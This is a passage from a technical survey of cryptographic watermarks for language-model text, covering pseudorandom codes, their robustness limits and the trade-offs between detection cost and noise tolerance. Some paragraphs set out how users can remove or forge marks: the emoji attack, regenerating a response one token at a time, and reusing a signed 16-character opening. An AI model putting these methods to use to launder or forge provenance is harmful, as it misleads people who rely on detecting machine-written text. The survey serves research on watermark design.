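A reader who copies only the second half of a response also loses the seed, so a second version of the scheme renews it. Once the text since the last seed reaches an entropy of (2/ln 2) · λ√ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, that whole block of text becomes the seed for the next block. The detector tries every possible block as a seed and every possible end for the marked text after it. In the 2024 version of the paper, Christ and colleagues number positions from the start of each block, so the detector works regardless of where in the response an excerpt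 began. It finds the mark in any excerpt of L bits with an entropy of at least (8/ln 2) · λ√L, because such an excerpt must contain two whole neighbouring blocks.

The excerpt has to be intact, however. An editor who changes one token in every block ruins every seed. At λ = 16 and 1.7 bits per token, a block is about 12,500 tokens long, so changing 0.008% of the text is enough. If each bit flips at random with probability 1/10, a 128-bit seed survives with a probability of about one in 700,000, which falls exponentially as λ grows. The scheme therefore cannot withstand a constant noise rate, as a pseudorandom code must.

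Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) write in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* that the scheme has an advantage over later, more robust ones. It works even if the entropy per token shrinks towards zero as λ grows, because the provider can compensate by generating longer text.

A user can also break every block without editing the text by hand. In the "emoji attack", the user asks the model to put an emoji between every two words and then deletes the emojis.

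Another attack removes any undetectable watermark if the user can specify how a response begins. The user keeps only the first token of a response, requests a continuation, keeps only the first token of that, and so on. Undetectability guarantees that each of these tokens has almost exactly the original model's distribution, so the assembled text is unmarked. Christ and colleagues calculated that generating an 8,000-token text this way would cost $960 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, against $0.48 for an ordinary request.

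### A signature that anyone can check

So far, only the holder of the secret key can run the detector. This is a problem when someone wants to check a medical summary without showing it to the provider, or when a court has to decide whether the provider's own model wrote something. Publishing the key would let anyone watermark any text. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify with a public key.

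The provider lets the model write a short stretch of ℓ tokens, hashes it and signs the hash. It then encodes the signature with an error-correcting code and masks the result with a second hash of the same stretch, so the bits look random. To embed each bit, it resamples the next ℓ tokens until they hash to that bit. The detector treats every stretch of ℓ tokens as a possible signed stretch, recovers the bits from the text that follows, and checks the signature.

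The error-correcting code is meant to handle predictable text. After "Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "Rex", and if "Rex" hashes to the wrong bit, the sampler must accept the error. The code can repair a few such errors, but it does little against edits, because each hash also depends on all the earlier blocks of the same signature, so changing one token scrambles the bits from there on. The theorem guarantees detection only if a run twice as long as a full signature block is unedited. In the experiments, a signature block took about 1,000 or 2,000 tokens, depending on the settings.

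Digital signatures, like PRFs, follow from one-way functions, but the rest of the proof also treats the hash functions as random oracles and assumes that no stretch of ℓ tokens is too predictable, whatever the prompt. Without that second assumption, the output may differ noticeably from the model's. Christ, Gunn and Zamir need entropy only for detection, whereas this scheme also needs it for invisibility. The mark is invisible only to people without the public key.

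Fairoze and colleagues say that a forged text would have to consist overwhelmingly of genuine marked text. Their theorem guarantees only that it shares a run of length ℓ with some genuine text, and in the experiments ℓ was 16 or 32 characters. Anyone with the public key can compute the hashes, so a forger could copy a genuine opening of 16 characters, reuse its signature, and choose new wording that hashes to the same bits. Signing a longer opening would make such a forgery harder to pass off.

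In tests with Mistral 7B, a small open model, the signature scheme generated text about twice as fast as the team's implementation of Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme. Detection took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 10 to 10,000 seconds for the other scheme, although the faster detector was given the signature's starting position. GPT-4 Turbo gave watermarked and unwatermarked text similar quality scores. This is weak evidence for a guarantee about all possible distinguishers, because it tests only one.

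### Users who ask more than once

The usual definitions of robustness consider one response to one prompt, where the prompt is fixed before the provider chooses the key. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) object that people don't use chatbots that way. Users refine their prompts and combine several answers into one text, which these definitions don't cover.

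A contrived example shows that robustness for a single prompt fixed in advance does not imply robustness against adaptive users. Any sound and robust scheme can be altered to leave its answer unmarked whenever the prompt already contains marked text. A prompt fixed in advance almost never contains marked text, so the altered scheme still meets the one-prompt definition. But a user who pastes in the first answer and asks for a rewrite gets unmarked text. Cohen and colleagues found no general way to derive adaptive robustness from one-prompt robustness, and they withdrew an earlier claim to have done so for certain schemes.

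Cohen and colleagues' own definition lets the user send any number of prompts, choosing each based on earlier answers, and then produce a final text by any efficient method. The detector must find the mark whenever that text "approximates enough blocks" of the answers. A block is a stretch with enough entropy, and each scheme specifies how many blocks are enough and how close the approximation must be. They prove that Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme meets this definition with one block, copied exactly. A user can mix answers from a hundred prompts with original writing, and the detector will still find the mark if one block remains intact.

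Any undetectable, sound scheme with this property can be turned into one that traces text to a user's account. A provider with 180 million users needs 28 bits to tell them apart. It makes two keys for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and marks different blocks with the keys that match the bits of the user's number. Tracing requires no new cryptographic assumption, but it needs many more intact blocks than detection, on the order of λ for every bit of the number.

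One-way functions are thus enough for an undetectable watermark with a negligible rate of false alarms, even against users who adapt their prompts. In Mazor and colleagues' comparison, every scheme that also survives scattered changes to a fixed fraction of the text relies on a stronger or more specific assumption.

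## Turning a pseudorandom code into a watermark, and back

A watermark cannot survive scattered changes if it depends on an exact stretch of earlier text, as Christ, Gunn and Zamir's seed does. Christ and Gunn's sampler instead draws a fresh codeword from a pseudorandom code for each response and steers the text towards it. The finished text is a damaged copy of the codeword, and the detector runs the code's decoder on that text.

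### Embedding a codeword

Suppose again that the model writes in bits and gives the next bit a probability p of being 1. Let x be the matching bit of the codeword. The sampler outputs 1 with probability

p + min(p, 1 − p) if x = 1, and p − min(p, 1 − p) if x = 0.

To anyone without the key, x looks like a fair coin flip, so the upward and downward nudges cancel and the average stays at p. The nudges can't be larger because one of the two probabilities is already 0 or 1.

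When p = 0.7, the sampler always outputs 1 if the codeword bit is 1, and outputs 1 with probability 0.4 if the bit is 0. The two bit values are equally likely, so the overall probability of outputting 1 is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, which matches p. The output disagrees with the codeword only when the codeword bit is 0 and the sampler outputs 1, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Mazor and colleagues describe the same rule differently. A bit that is 1 with probability 0.7 behaves like a fair coin flip 60% of the time and like a fixed 1 the other 40%. The sampler replaces the coin flip with the codeword bit and keeps the fixed 1 unchanged.

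Each output bit differs from its codeword bit with probability |p − 1/2|. If the output bit is a fair coin flip, it always matches the codeword bit. A bit with p = 0.99 differs 49% of the time, and a certain bit differs half the time, so it carries no information about the codeword. Predictable text therefore adds noise to the codeword even before anyone edits the text.

Undetectability follows from the same kind of reduction as for PRFs. An observer who could detect the watermark could also tell codewords from random strings.

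The watermark's robustness depends on how many errors the code can correct. If every bit has p = 0.7 and an editor then flips each bit with probability 0.1, the share of response bits that disagree with the codeword rises from 20% to 26% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). The code must therefore correct an error rate of 26% for the watermark to survive edits to 10% of the bits. It must also withstand an editor who has studied many earlier responses. Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues proved in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) that a slight modification of Christ and Gunn's code does this, which settled a conjecture by Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach.

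A long response contains many codewords in a row, so a cropped passage still carries the mark if it includes one whole block with enough entropy. But a model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so the errors in one block can depend on the codewords before it, and therefore on the code's key. The code's guarantee doesn't cover such errors, which Christ and Gunn overlooked in an earlier version of their paper. The corrected scheme combines each codeword with its own random mask, which the provider stores in the key.

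Christ and Gunn prove that if a block has more than c bits of empirical entropy per binary digit, then at most a fraction 1/2 − c²/16 of its digits differ from the codeword, except with negligible probability. For a token with 1.7 bits of entropy and 17 binary digits, c is 0.1 and the bound is 49.94%. The error rate for typical text should be somewhat lower. It would be 45% if one digit in ten were a fair coin flip and the rest were fixed, and about 48.7% if the entropy were spread evenly. Either way, the decoder receives mostly noise and needs long codewords. The guarantee also requires entropy proportional to the length of the text, whereas the scheme from one-way functions requires entropy that grows only with the square root of the length.

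### From a watermark back to a code

A pseudorandom code is thus enough for a robust, undetectable watermark. Alrabiah and colleagues explain why it is also necessary. Imagine asking a model for a random sequence of the words "apple" and "orange", and suppose that it complies perfectly, choosing each word with probability 1/2. Any watermarking scheme for this model gives a code:

- The encoder runs the watermarked model on this prompt and writes 1 for each "apple" and 0 for each "orange".
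- The decoder turns the bits back into words and runs the watermark detector.

If the watermark is undetectable, the encoder's outputs look like fresh random strings, no matter how many an observer collects. If it is sound, the decoder rejects strings that are independent of the key. If it survives random swaps of the two words at a constant rate, the decoder tolerates bit flips at the same rate. These three properties define a zero-bit, secret-key PRC.

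A short program that gives each of two tokens probability 1/2 at every step counts as a language model under the formal definition, so a general-purpose watermarking scheme has to work for it. Suppose someone built such a scheme from one-way functions in a black-box way, with robustness to a constant noise rate. Running it on the coin-flip program would give a black-box construction of a PRC from one-way functions. Garg and colleagues proved that no such construction exists, so no such watermarking scheme exists either.

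Real models rarely choose between two words with equal probability, but a watermark can still be turned into a pseudorandom code if the bias is small. Suppose a model chooses between "apple" and "orange" at every step, and writes "apple" 55% of the time. The encoder can change one "apple" in eleven, chosen at random, into "orange". This alters 5% of the words and makes the two equally likely. A watermark that tolerates more errors than the noise causes can survive these changes too.

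### What a designer could give up

The converse needs a prompt whose answers look like uniform bits, so it would fail for a watermark that is guaranteed to be robust only on ordinary prose and leaves random sequences unmarked. A theorem that covers all text above some level of entropy, as Christ and Gunn's does, also covers coin flips, which have the most entropy a bit can have. To exclude them, a designer would need a proof that relies on some property of prose that coin flips lack, and a definition of prose precise enough to use in that proof.

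A watermark can also avoid the separation by giving up tolerance to scattered edits, as Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme does. Applying that scheme to the coin-flip program gives a code that works only if blocks of it remain intact, and the separation doesn't rule out such codes.

A provider could also leave its text unmarked, log every response and compare suspect texts with the log. This is undetectable and can tolerate heavy editing, but it doesn't fit the definition of a PRC, because the log grows with every response and the encoder and decoder of a PRC share only a fixed key.

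The remaining option is to accept a weaker guarantee than undetectability. Kuditipudi and colleagues' watermark, which uses a list of secret numbers, survives many edits without any hardness assumption. But with a single starting point its answers repeat, so it fails as a PRC on the second sample.

Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, also aim for distortion-freeness. Their schemes hash the preceding tokens with a secret key to get a random value, which gives each possible next token a score. They then shift probability towards high-scoring tokens while keeping each token's probability the same when averaged over the random value. If the hash covers the last four tokens, a sequence of apples and oranges has only 16 possible contexts, and each context always shifts the probabilities in the same way, so an observer could find the pattern by counting.

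### Text with one bit of entropy per token

The coin-flip program's output is the easiest text to mark. Real text is much harder because it is more predictable. Tsur and colleagues report that in routine tasks, Llama and Mistral models (two families of open models) give a single token at least half the probability in over 90% of their next-token distributions. Computer code is often close to deterministic. Alrabiah and colleagues put the entropy of typical language models at around one bit per word.

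Spreading this entropy over 17 binary digits wastes most of it. It also makes the noise model unrealistic, since replacing one word changes several digits at once. Christ and Gunn suggest using only the first digit of each token, but that digit may be nearly certain. A Huffman code, which gives common tokens shorter labels, can balance the first digit, but only if the designer knows roughly how often the model will use each token.

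In 2024, Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra instead used a code with a large alphabet. It survives almost any fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even when an adversary chooses them. However, the sampler can match a symbol reliably only if the model has a comparably large number of likely tokens. In their 2025 paper on permuted codes, Christ and colleagues call this entropy requirement unrealistically high.

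Mazor and colleagues keep the codeword binary and the tokens whole. They use a secret random hash function that assigns each token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. To choose the next token, the sampler does the following:

1. It draws two tokens independently from the model's distribution.
2. If their hashes differ, it outputs the one whose hash equals the codeword bit.
3. If their hashes agree, it outputs either one at random.

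Since the codeword bit looks random, the output looks like a random choice between two honest samples, which is itself an honest sample.

When the model gives a token a probability of at most 1/2, the token carries at least one bit of empirical entropy, and Mazor and colleagues show that the two draws differ with probability at least 1/2. Different tokens have different hashes half the time, so with probability at least 1/4 the sampler can choose between a token that matches the codeword bit and one that doesn't. Otherwise, both draws have the same hash, which matches the bit half the time. The total chance of a match is at least 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8.

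If a fraction δ of the tokens carry at least one bit, the disagreement with the codeword is therefore at most about 1/2 − δ/8. Peaked distributions can still contribute. When the most likely token has probability 0.8, one draw in five produces another token, which carries more than two bits. With δ = 0.2, the disagreement is at most about 47.5%.

Using a new hash function for every token would keep the errors independent, but deleting one token would pair all the later ones with the wrong functions. With a single function for the whole response, the watermark could fail completely. For example, if the model keeps choosing between the same two words, there is a 50% chance that the function gives both the same hash, and then the text carries no trace of the codeword. Mazor and colleagues use one function per codeword, so a bad function spoils only one block.

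Mazor and colleagues compare their results with earlier ones in a table, which appears below in slightly condensed form. Four of the terms need explaining:

- "Subexponential LPN" is the assumption that random linear equations over bits, with some answers flipped, look random even to attackers with far more than polynomial time.
- "Local weak PRFs" look random on random inputs although each key uses only a few of the input bits.
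- "Permuted codes" refers to the conjecture that a certain known code looks random once someone has secretly shuffled its positions and added noise.
- "Random errors" is the heuristic assumption that embedding errors fall independently and at a constant rate.

| Scheme | Entropy needed per token | Changes it survives | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | Proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size | Random substitutions of just under half | Subexponential LPN |
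| Christ and Gunn, with deletions | Same | The same substitutions, plus random deletions of almost any fraction | Subexponential LPN and random errors |
| Golowich and Moitra | Grows with the security parameter | Almost any fraction of edits, chosen by an adversary | Local weak PRFs |
| Christ and colleagues (2025) | Proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size | A small constant fraction of edits, chosen by an adversary | Permuted codes |
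| Mazor and colleagues | Constant | Random substitutions of just under half | Subexponential LPN |
| Mazor and colleagues, with deletions | Constant | The same substitutions, plus random deletions of almost any fraction | Subexponential LPN and random errors, or a stronger binary code than any now known |
| Mazor and colleagues, with edits | Constant, across the whole output | A small constant fraction of edits, chosen by an adversary | Permuted codes |

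"Constant" means that a fixed share of the tokens in a long enough passage must carry one bit each, regardless of vocabulary size. A "random substitution" in Mazor and colleagues' rows is closer to real editing than a bit flip is. The editor decides in advance how to replace each word, for example with a synonym or a black bar, and then replaces words at random places.

Mazor and colleagues themselves call the heuristic assumption in the rows with deletions unrealistic, because words in natural language depend on one another and vary widely in entropy. The last row avoids this assumption but tolerates very few edits. The tolerated edit rate scales roughly with the fourth power of the share of tokens that carry a bit. If that share is one tenth, the scheme tolerates on the order of one edit per 10,000 tokens, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

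### Limits that no assumption removes

Some limits on robustness hold no matter what cryptography turns out to be possible. Suppose an editor replaces every bit of a marked text with a fresh coin flip. The result is a random string independent of the key, so a sound detector must reject it, even though only about half of the bits have changed. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves that for text over an alphabet of q symbols, no sound scheme can survive independent random changes to more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of the text's symbols, which is one half for bits.

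The proof does not rely on undetectability or on limits on computing power. Accepting more false alarms helps little, since a detector that wrongly flags half of all random strings still misses about half of the texts changed beyond the threshold. Francati and colleagues also construct a code that works at any rate below the threshold, so the bound is exact. Christ and Gunn's scheme already comes arbitrarily close to the bound for random bit flips.

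For a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, 1 − 1/q is 99.999%, but the number of likely choices for each token matters more than the size of the vocabulary. Mazor and colleagues consider a response of 100 tokens, each of which is "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. An adversary who may change 50 of them can reach more than half of all possible sequences. A detector that still recognised the mark after any 50 changes would therefore flag a random sequence at least half the time.

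A code that carries a message can tolerate fewer errors than one that doesn't. Two random-looking codewords differ in about half of their positions, so a string midway between them differs from each in only about a quarter. Alrabiah and colleagues conclude that no code carrying even a one-bit message can withstand an adversary who changes a quarter of the symbols.

Ordinary image edits can reach these limits. Francati and colleagues found that, for an image watermark built from a PRC, cropping and resizing a picture flipped about half of the underlying bits. The decoder consistently failed, even though the picture looked intact.

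A limit of another kind applies to users who want a good answer and don't care whether it resembles the original. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible, even with a secret key, under three premises:

- The attacker can judge how well a text answers the prompt, at least up to the quality of the model's own answers.
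- The attacker can make random changes that preserve quality with a probability bounded away from zero, and a long enough series of such changes leads to a typical good answer, regardless of the starting point.
- The detector has a low rate of false alarms.

The third premise ensures that a typical good answer reached independently of the key is almost certainly unmarked. The attacker need not be able to write an equally good answer alone, so the theorem is stronger than the observation that a capable writer doesn't need the model.

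The theorem depends mostly on the second premise. *Sandcastles in the Storm*, a 2025 paper that revisits the theorem, states this premise formally as requiring that the changes lead to a single long-run distribution over the answers at each quality level considered. Zhang and colleagues concede that the premise fails for a prompt with only one good answer, but nobody can watermark that answer either. They argue that a watermark needs many good answers to choose from, so the premise should hold wherever watermarking is feasible. This argument makes the premise plausible but doesn't prove it, because a prompt can have many good answers that small changes don't connect. Even when the answers are connected, the number of changes needed may be very large, and the theorem gives no general figure.

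The theorem also does not rule out what Zhang and colleagues call weak watermarks, which are guaranteed to survive only a specified kind or amount of change. Every watermark built from a pseudorandom code is weak in this sense.

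## Codes that one-way functions can give

One-way functions are enough to build a pseudorandom code that tolerates any sub-constant noise rate, however slowly the rate shrinks as the security parameter λ grows. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (Ghentiyala and Guruswami, 2025) gives a short construction that needs only black-box access to a PRF.

### One intact block is enough

The codeword is a long sequence of blocks. For each block, the encoder picks a fresh random seed r and writes r followed by PRF(r), computed with the secret key. The decoder applies the PRF to the seed in every block it receives and reports the mark if at least one result matches the rest of its block.

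In the simplest version, which Garg and colleagues use, a block matches only if all its bits survive. Suppose the seeds and the PRF outputs have 40 bits each, and each bit flips with probability 1/10. An 80-bit block then stays intact with probability 0.9⁸⁰, or about one in 4,600. The codeword needs about 4,600 blocks to contain one intact block on average, and about 21,000 to contain at least one with 99% probability. An unrelated string matches at any given block with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so with 21,000 blocks, about one unrelated text in 50 million triggers a false alarm.

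Ghentiyala and Guruswami's own decoder is more forgiving. A flipped bit in the seed changes the whole PRF output, but a flipped bit in the output spoils only itself. Their decoder therefore accepts a block if the output is merely close to the recomputed one. Only the 40 seed bits have to survive, so the number of blocks falls to its square root:

| Share of bits flipped | Blocks per intact 80-bit block | Blocks per intact 40-bit seed |
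|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 4,600 | 68 |
| 20% | 57 million | 7,500 |

In exchange, the outputs must be longer so that the decoder can distinguish a damaged output from an unrelated one. At 20% noise, a damaged 400-bit output differs from the recomputed one in about 80 places, and an unrelated output differs in about 200. The standard deviations are 8 and 10, so a threshold of 130 differences separates the two reliably. The codeword then has about 3.3 million bits, compared with 4.5 billion in the simplest version.

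The code also tolerates a few insertions and deletions. An inserted bit corrupts the block it lands in and shifts all the later ones, but a decoder that tries every starting position will still find the shifted blocks.

Ghentiyala and Guruswami note that similar constructions from PRFs, including Christ, Gunn and Zamir's watermark, seem to tolerate only noise rates well below 1/log λ. Noise at such rates leaves most seeds of slightly more than log λ bits intact, so a scheme can depend on one particular seed. A scheme that uses many independent seeds can still work when most of them are corrupted.

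### Why constant noise defeats the code

Two blocks with the same seed have the same output. In random data, a 40-bit string occasionally recurs, but the 40 bits after it almost certainly differ. An observer who finds the same 80 bits twice has therefore probably detected the mark.

By the birthday paradox, 40-bit seeds start to repeat after about a million blocks. At 10% noise, with 4,600 blocks per codeword, an observer needs about 230 codewords to find a repeat. At 20% noise, a single codeword of 57 million blocks contains about 1,500 pairs of identical blocks. Longer seeds make repeats more common at this noise level, because they survive less often and so the codeword needs more blocks. With 64-bit seeds and outputs, a codeword needs 2.5 trillion blocks and contains about 170,000 identical pairs.

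The more forgiving decoder postpones the problem but doesn't solve it. The definition of a pseudorandom code lets the observer collect any polynomial number of codewords, and this puts two demands on the length of the seeds:

- **Seeds must rarely repeat.** If they have C · log₂ λ bits for some constant C, there are only λ^C possible seeds, and repeats appear after about λ^(C/2) blocks. An efficient observer can collect that many, so the length must grow faster than any constant multiple of log λ.
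- **Some seeds must survive.** If each bit flips with a constant probability p, a seed of C · log₂ λ bits survives with probability λ^(−cC), where c = log₂(1/(1 − p)). A polynomial number of blocks is then enough. But if the length grows faster than log λ, the chance of survival falls below 1/f(λ) for every polynomial f, and no codeword of polynomial length has enough blocks.

No seed length meets both demands at a constant noise rate p. But if p shrinks toward zero as λ grows, Ghentiyala and Guruswami can use seeds of about (log₂ λ)/√p bits. The factor 1/√p then grows without limit, so the probability of a repeated seed becomes negligible. Noise flips an average of √p · log₂ λ bits per seed, which grows more slowly than log λ, so enough seeds survive. At λ = 128 and p = 1%, for instance, seeds have 70 bits and about half of them survive.

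Pseudorandomness then follows as it does for Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme, because every PRF output looks like a fresh random string unless a seed repeats. Garg and colleagues proved that the limit on noise applies to every black-box construction from one-way functions, so arranging the seeds differently can't remove it.

For a watermark, the error rate is constant even if nobody edits the text, because the model's output probabilities already introduce errors into the codeword. If 45% of the digits disagree with the codeword, independently of one another, a 40-bit seed comes through intact in about one in 24 billion blocks. The block code therefore can't mark ordinary text this way.

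### Larger symbols

The block code can survive constant noise if its symbols are larger than bits. Ghentiyala and Guruswami credit this observation to Miranda Christ. Suppose each symbol carries b bits and has probability δ of being replaced by a random symbol. A seed of s bits then occupies only s/b symbols, so noise has far fewer chances to corrupt it.

Suppose b grows with λ, however slowly, and each seed has √b · log₂ λ bits. The seeds are then long enough to avoid repeats. Each seed occupies (log₂ λ)/√b symbols and survives with probability λ^(−c/√b), where c is now log₂(1/(1 − δ)). As b grows, the exponent approaches zero, so the codeword needs relatively few blocks. This works for any constant δ below 1.

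Ghentiyala and Guruswami suggest grouping the bits of their original code into symbols, but their seeds are too long for this. For an alphabet of q symbols, each seed has √q · log₂ λ bits, or √q · log₂ λ/log₂ q symbols. This length grows faster than log λ, so too few seeds would survive constant noise. The shorter seeds above correct this.

If a language model chose uniformly among 2¹⁷ tokens, each token would carry 17 bits. A block consisting of a 68-bit seed and a 68-bit output would then take eight tokens. If an editor replaced a random 10% of the tokens, 43% of the blocks would survive, and about 19 tokens would contain one intact block on average. If the editor replaced 50%, that would rise to about 2,000 tokens. Even with 255-bit seeds and outputs, about 700 tokens would be enough at 10%. If real text had this much entropy, one-way functions would give a practical robust watermark at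 realistic key lengths.

The code survives random changes to half the tokens, but an editor who knows where the blocks begin can destroy every block of eight tokens by changing one token in each. If the alphabet grows slowly with λ, each block contains more symbols as λ grows, and the share of tokens that the editor must change shrinks towards zero.

The provider can prevent this attack by shuffling the symbols into a secret order and keeping that order in the key. An editor without the key can't tell which symbols belong to the same block, so even carefully chosen changes fall on the blocks at random. Ghentiyala and Guruswami combine such a shuffle with random masks elsewhere in their paper, and they note that similar techniques would protect the block code. After a shuffle, however, a single inserted token shifts every later symbol away from its expected position, and the decoder can no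 longer recover by looking for whole blocks.

### A code that carries a message

Döttling and colleagues built a different code from one-way functions, with an alphabet of 2^λ symbols. It can carry a message and tolerates a high rate of errors. The encoder takes three steps:

1. It encrypts the message with a secret-key scheme whose ciphertexts look random.
2. It applies a Reed–Solomon code, which treats the ciphertext as the coefficients of a polynomial and outputs the polynomial's values at n fixed points.
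3. It scrambles each value with a pseudorandom permutation, which is like a PRF except that the holder of the key can invert it.

The decoder undoes the scrambling, corrects the errors and decrypts the message.

Reed–Solomon codes can correct errors because two different polynomials with k coefficients agree at no more than k − 1 points. Suppose k is 100, the codeword has n = 1,000 values, and an adversary changes 450 of them. The true polynomial still matches the other 550. Any other polynomial matches at most 99 of those 550 and at most all 450 of the changed values, or 549 in total. The true polynomial is therefore the best match regardless of which values the adversary changed, and efficient algorithms can find it.

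The third step hides the polynomial. The permutation's outputs look random, except that equal inputs give equal outputs, so an observer can see when a value repeats. With 2¹²⁸ possible symbols, the chance of any repeat among a trillion values is about 10⁻¹⁵.

This argument needs a huge alphabet. With 256 symbols, values repeat constantly, and the permutation is just a fixed substitution table. With bits, it can only swap 0 and 1 or leave them alone. Scrambling the symbols is essential even if the encoder adds other protections. Christ and colleagues proved that a Reed–Solomon code with unscrambled symbols can remain recognisable even after its positions are secretly shuffled and noise is added. Their own codes scramble both the positions and the symbols, which come from a smaller alphabet, but the security of these codes rests on a conjecture.

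### From symbols back to bits

Garg and colleagues remark that a pseudorandom code over a large alphabet implies a binary one. This seems to contradict Döttling's result. If one-way functions give a large-alphabet code that tolerates constant noise, they should also give the binary code that Garg and colleagues proved impossible to build from them in a black-box way.

The resolution is that the binary code tolerates less noise. The natural conversion writes each symbol as b bits. If each bit flips with probability p, a symbol survives with probability (1 − p)^b, because all b bits must survive. If the original code can correct errors in 45% of its symbols, the binary version tolerates flips in about 7% of the bits with 8-bit symbols, 3.5% with 17-bit symbols, and less than 0.5% with 128-bit symbols.

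For any fixed alphabet, the tolerated noise rate is smaller but still constant, so the remark holds and the separation applies to the code. If b grows with λ, the tolerated noise rate shrinks roughly as 1/b. The conversion then gives only a binary code for sub-constant noise, which one-way functions already provide.

A real vocabulary has a fixed size, so the separation formally applies to codes that use one symbol per token. The good figures for uniform 17-bit tokens are consistent with this because they hold at particular key lengths, while the separation concerns what happens as λ grows without limit. The practical obstacle is that real text carries closer to 1 bit per token than 17.

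Suppose the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens. A designer could still assign each token a symbol from a large alphabet, as *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) does with a random map from the vocabulary to the code's alphabet. But each codeword symbol is random among q possibilities, and the two available tokens cover at most two of them. A sampler that preserves the model's distribution can therefore match each codeword symbol with probability at most 2/q, which is one in eight for 16 symbols and one in 65,536 for 2¹⁷ symbols. A larger alphabet makes the code more tolerant of noise, but it also makes the text a noisier copy of the codeword.

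Alternatively, the designer could spread each symbol over many tokens. A 40-bit seed then takes 40 tokens, even if the sampler can embed one perfect bit in each. If an editor changes 10% of the tokens, the all-or-nothing block code again needs about 4,600 blocks of 80 tokens, or about 370,000 in total. Döttling's code would need 128 tokens for each 128-bit symbol. If it can correct errors in 45% of its symbols, it survives random changes to about one token in 210, and the rate it can survive falls as λ grows.

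Real models are less convenient than this example. *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (Liu and Sakzad, 2026) splits each token of two small models into 15 or 16 binary decisions and calculates how often each decision would disagree with a random codeword bit. The probability of disagreement was at least 49% for 65% of the decisions in Llama-2-7B and 36% of those in GPT-2, so these decisions carry almost no signal. Among decisions with a probability of at most 30%, the average was about 16%. At that rate, an 8-bit symbol would survive intact only about a quarter of the time, and a 16-bit symbol about 6% of the time. The detector would also have to know which decisions the encoder had used.

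A watermark could be limited to text with very high entropy per token, but that would exclude most ordinary prose, as well as the random sequences of "apple" and "orange" that Alrabiah and colleagues use to turn a watermark into a binary code.

### Numbering the responses

A scheme can also avoid the limit by keeping the seed out of the text. The provider numbers its responses 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses PRF(key, i) as the entire codeword for response i. It uses each number only once, so the codewords look random no matter how many an observer collects. The detector computes the codeword for every number used so far and checks whether the text agrees with any of them more than expected by chance.

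No particular part of the text has to survive. Suppose a codeword has 1,000 bits and 20% of them flip. The damaged copy agrees with the right codeword in about 800 places and with any other in about 500. If the detector requires agreement in at least 650 places, the chance of a false match is below 10⁻¹⁹ for each number and below one in 30 billion across a billion numbers. At the same noise rate, the block code needs millions of bits. The counter scheme also works at 45% noise. If the errors are independent, it then needs about 36,000 bits (2,100 tokens at 17 binary digits each) for the same error bounds.

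The disadvantage is that checking a text takes a thousand times as much work when there are a thousand times as many responses, even though the codewords need to be only slightly longer. With 36,000-bit codewords, a machine that generated and compared ten gigabytes of PRF output per second would take 7.5 minutes to check one text against a billion numbers and more than five days to check it against a trillion.

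The separation does not apply to this scheme because its encoder keeps state, as it would if it logged its responses. The counter helps only because it keeps the numbers small enough for the detector to search. Suppose a detector could quickly recognise a codeword with any number up to 2^λ. The encoder could then replace the counter with a random number, since repeats would have negligible probability. That would make the scheme an ordinary pseudorandom code, and the separation would apply.

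The list watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues is closely related. They mention that the provider could keep track of its place in the list and never reuse an entry, in which case T responses of m tokens each would need only mT entries. They instead chose to start each response at a random place in the list, which requires more than mT² entries.

A million responses of 100 tokens would need a list of 100 million entries with record-keeping and well over 100 trillion without it. On a laptop, one comparison with a list of 10,000 entries took between 0.004 and 3.21 seconds, depending on the version of the watermark. The time is proportional to the length of the list, so the slowest version, which was also the most robust, would need about nine hours for 100 million entries and a thousand years for 100 trillion. Kuditipudi and colleagues recommend only 256 entries in practice, because they found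 no noticeable loss of quality. But a list that short has only 256 starting points, so one is likely to recur within about 20 responses.

Earlier work left open whether fast detection, robustness and an undistorted distribution necessarily conflict. Later work showed that pseudorandom codes achieve all three under more specific assumptions, such as the hardness of learning parity with noise (LPN), but that no black-box construction from one-way functions can do so with an encoder that has no memory.

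### Sending the number separately, or keeping a log

The detector can skip the search if the response's number arrives with the text, for example in a file's metadata. Cryptographers call such a number a nonce, and encryption schemes routinely send one unencrypted with the ciphertext. One PRF computation is then enough to check the text, even after heavy editing. A date would also help, because the detector would have to search only the numbers used that day.

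This suits a publisher who wants to prove where a text came from, but it does little against a student who pastes the words into a new document, because the number isn't copied with them. Hiding the number in the text brings back the original problem of making it survive edits without being noticeable.

A log of unmarked responses must also be searched. The counter scheme is in effect a compressed log, since the provider can regenerate each codeword from a key and a number and doesn't have to store users' conversations. A provider that stores the full text, however, can build an index and avoid comparing a suspect text with every entry. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that the fastest version of their detector could use similar indexes, such as vector databases, but the provider would then have to store the list as well.

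Log comparison and watermarking also differ in whom they might falsely accuse. If someone pastes another person's essay into a chatbot and asks for an exact copy, the essay enters the log, and a simple comparison would then flag its real author. A watermark would leave almost no trace in the copy, because the model has hardly any choice about the next word when it is copying.

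## The 2025 proofs that generic cryptography cannot give noise-tolerant pseudorandom codes

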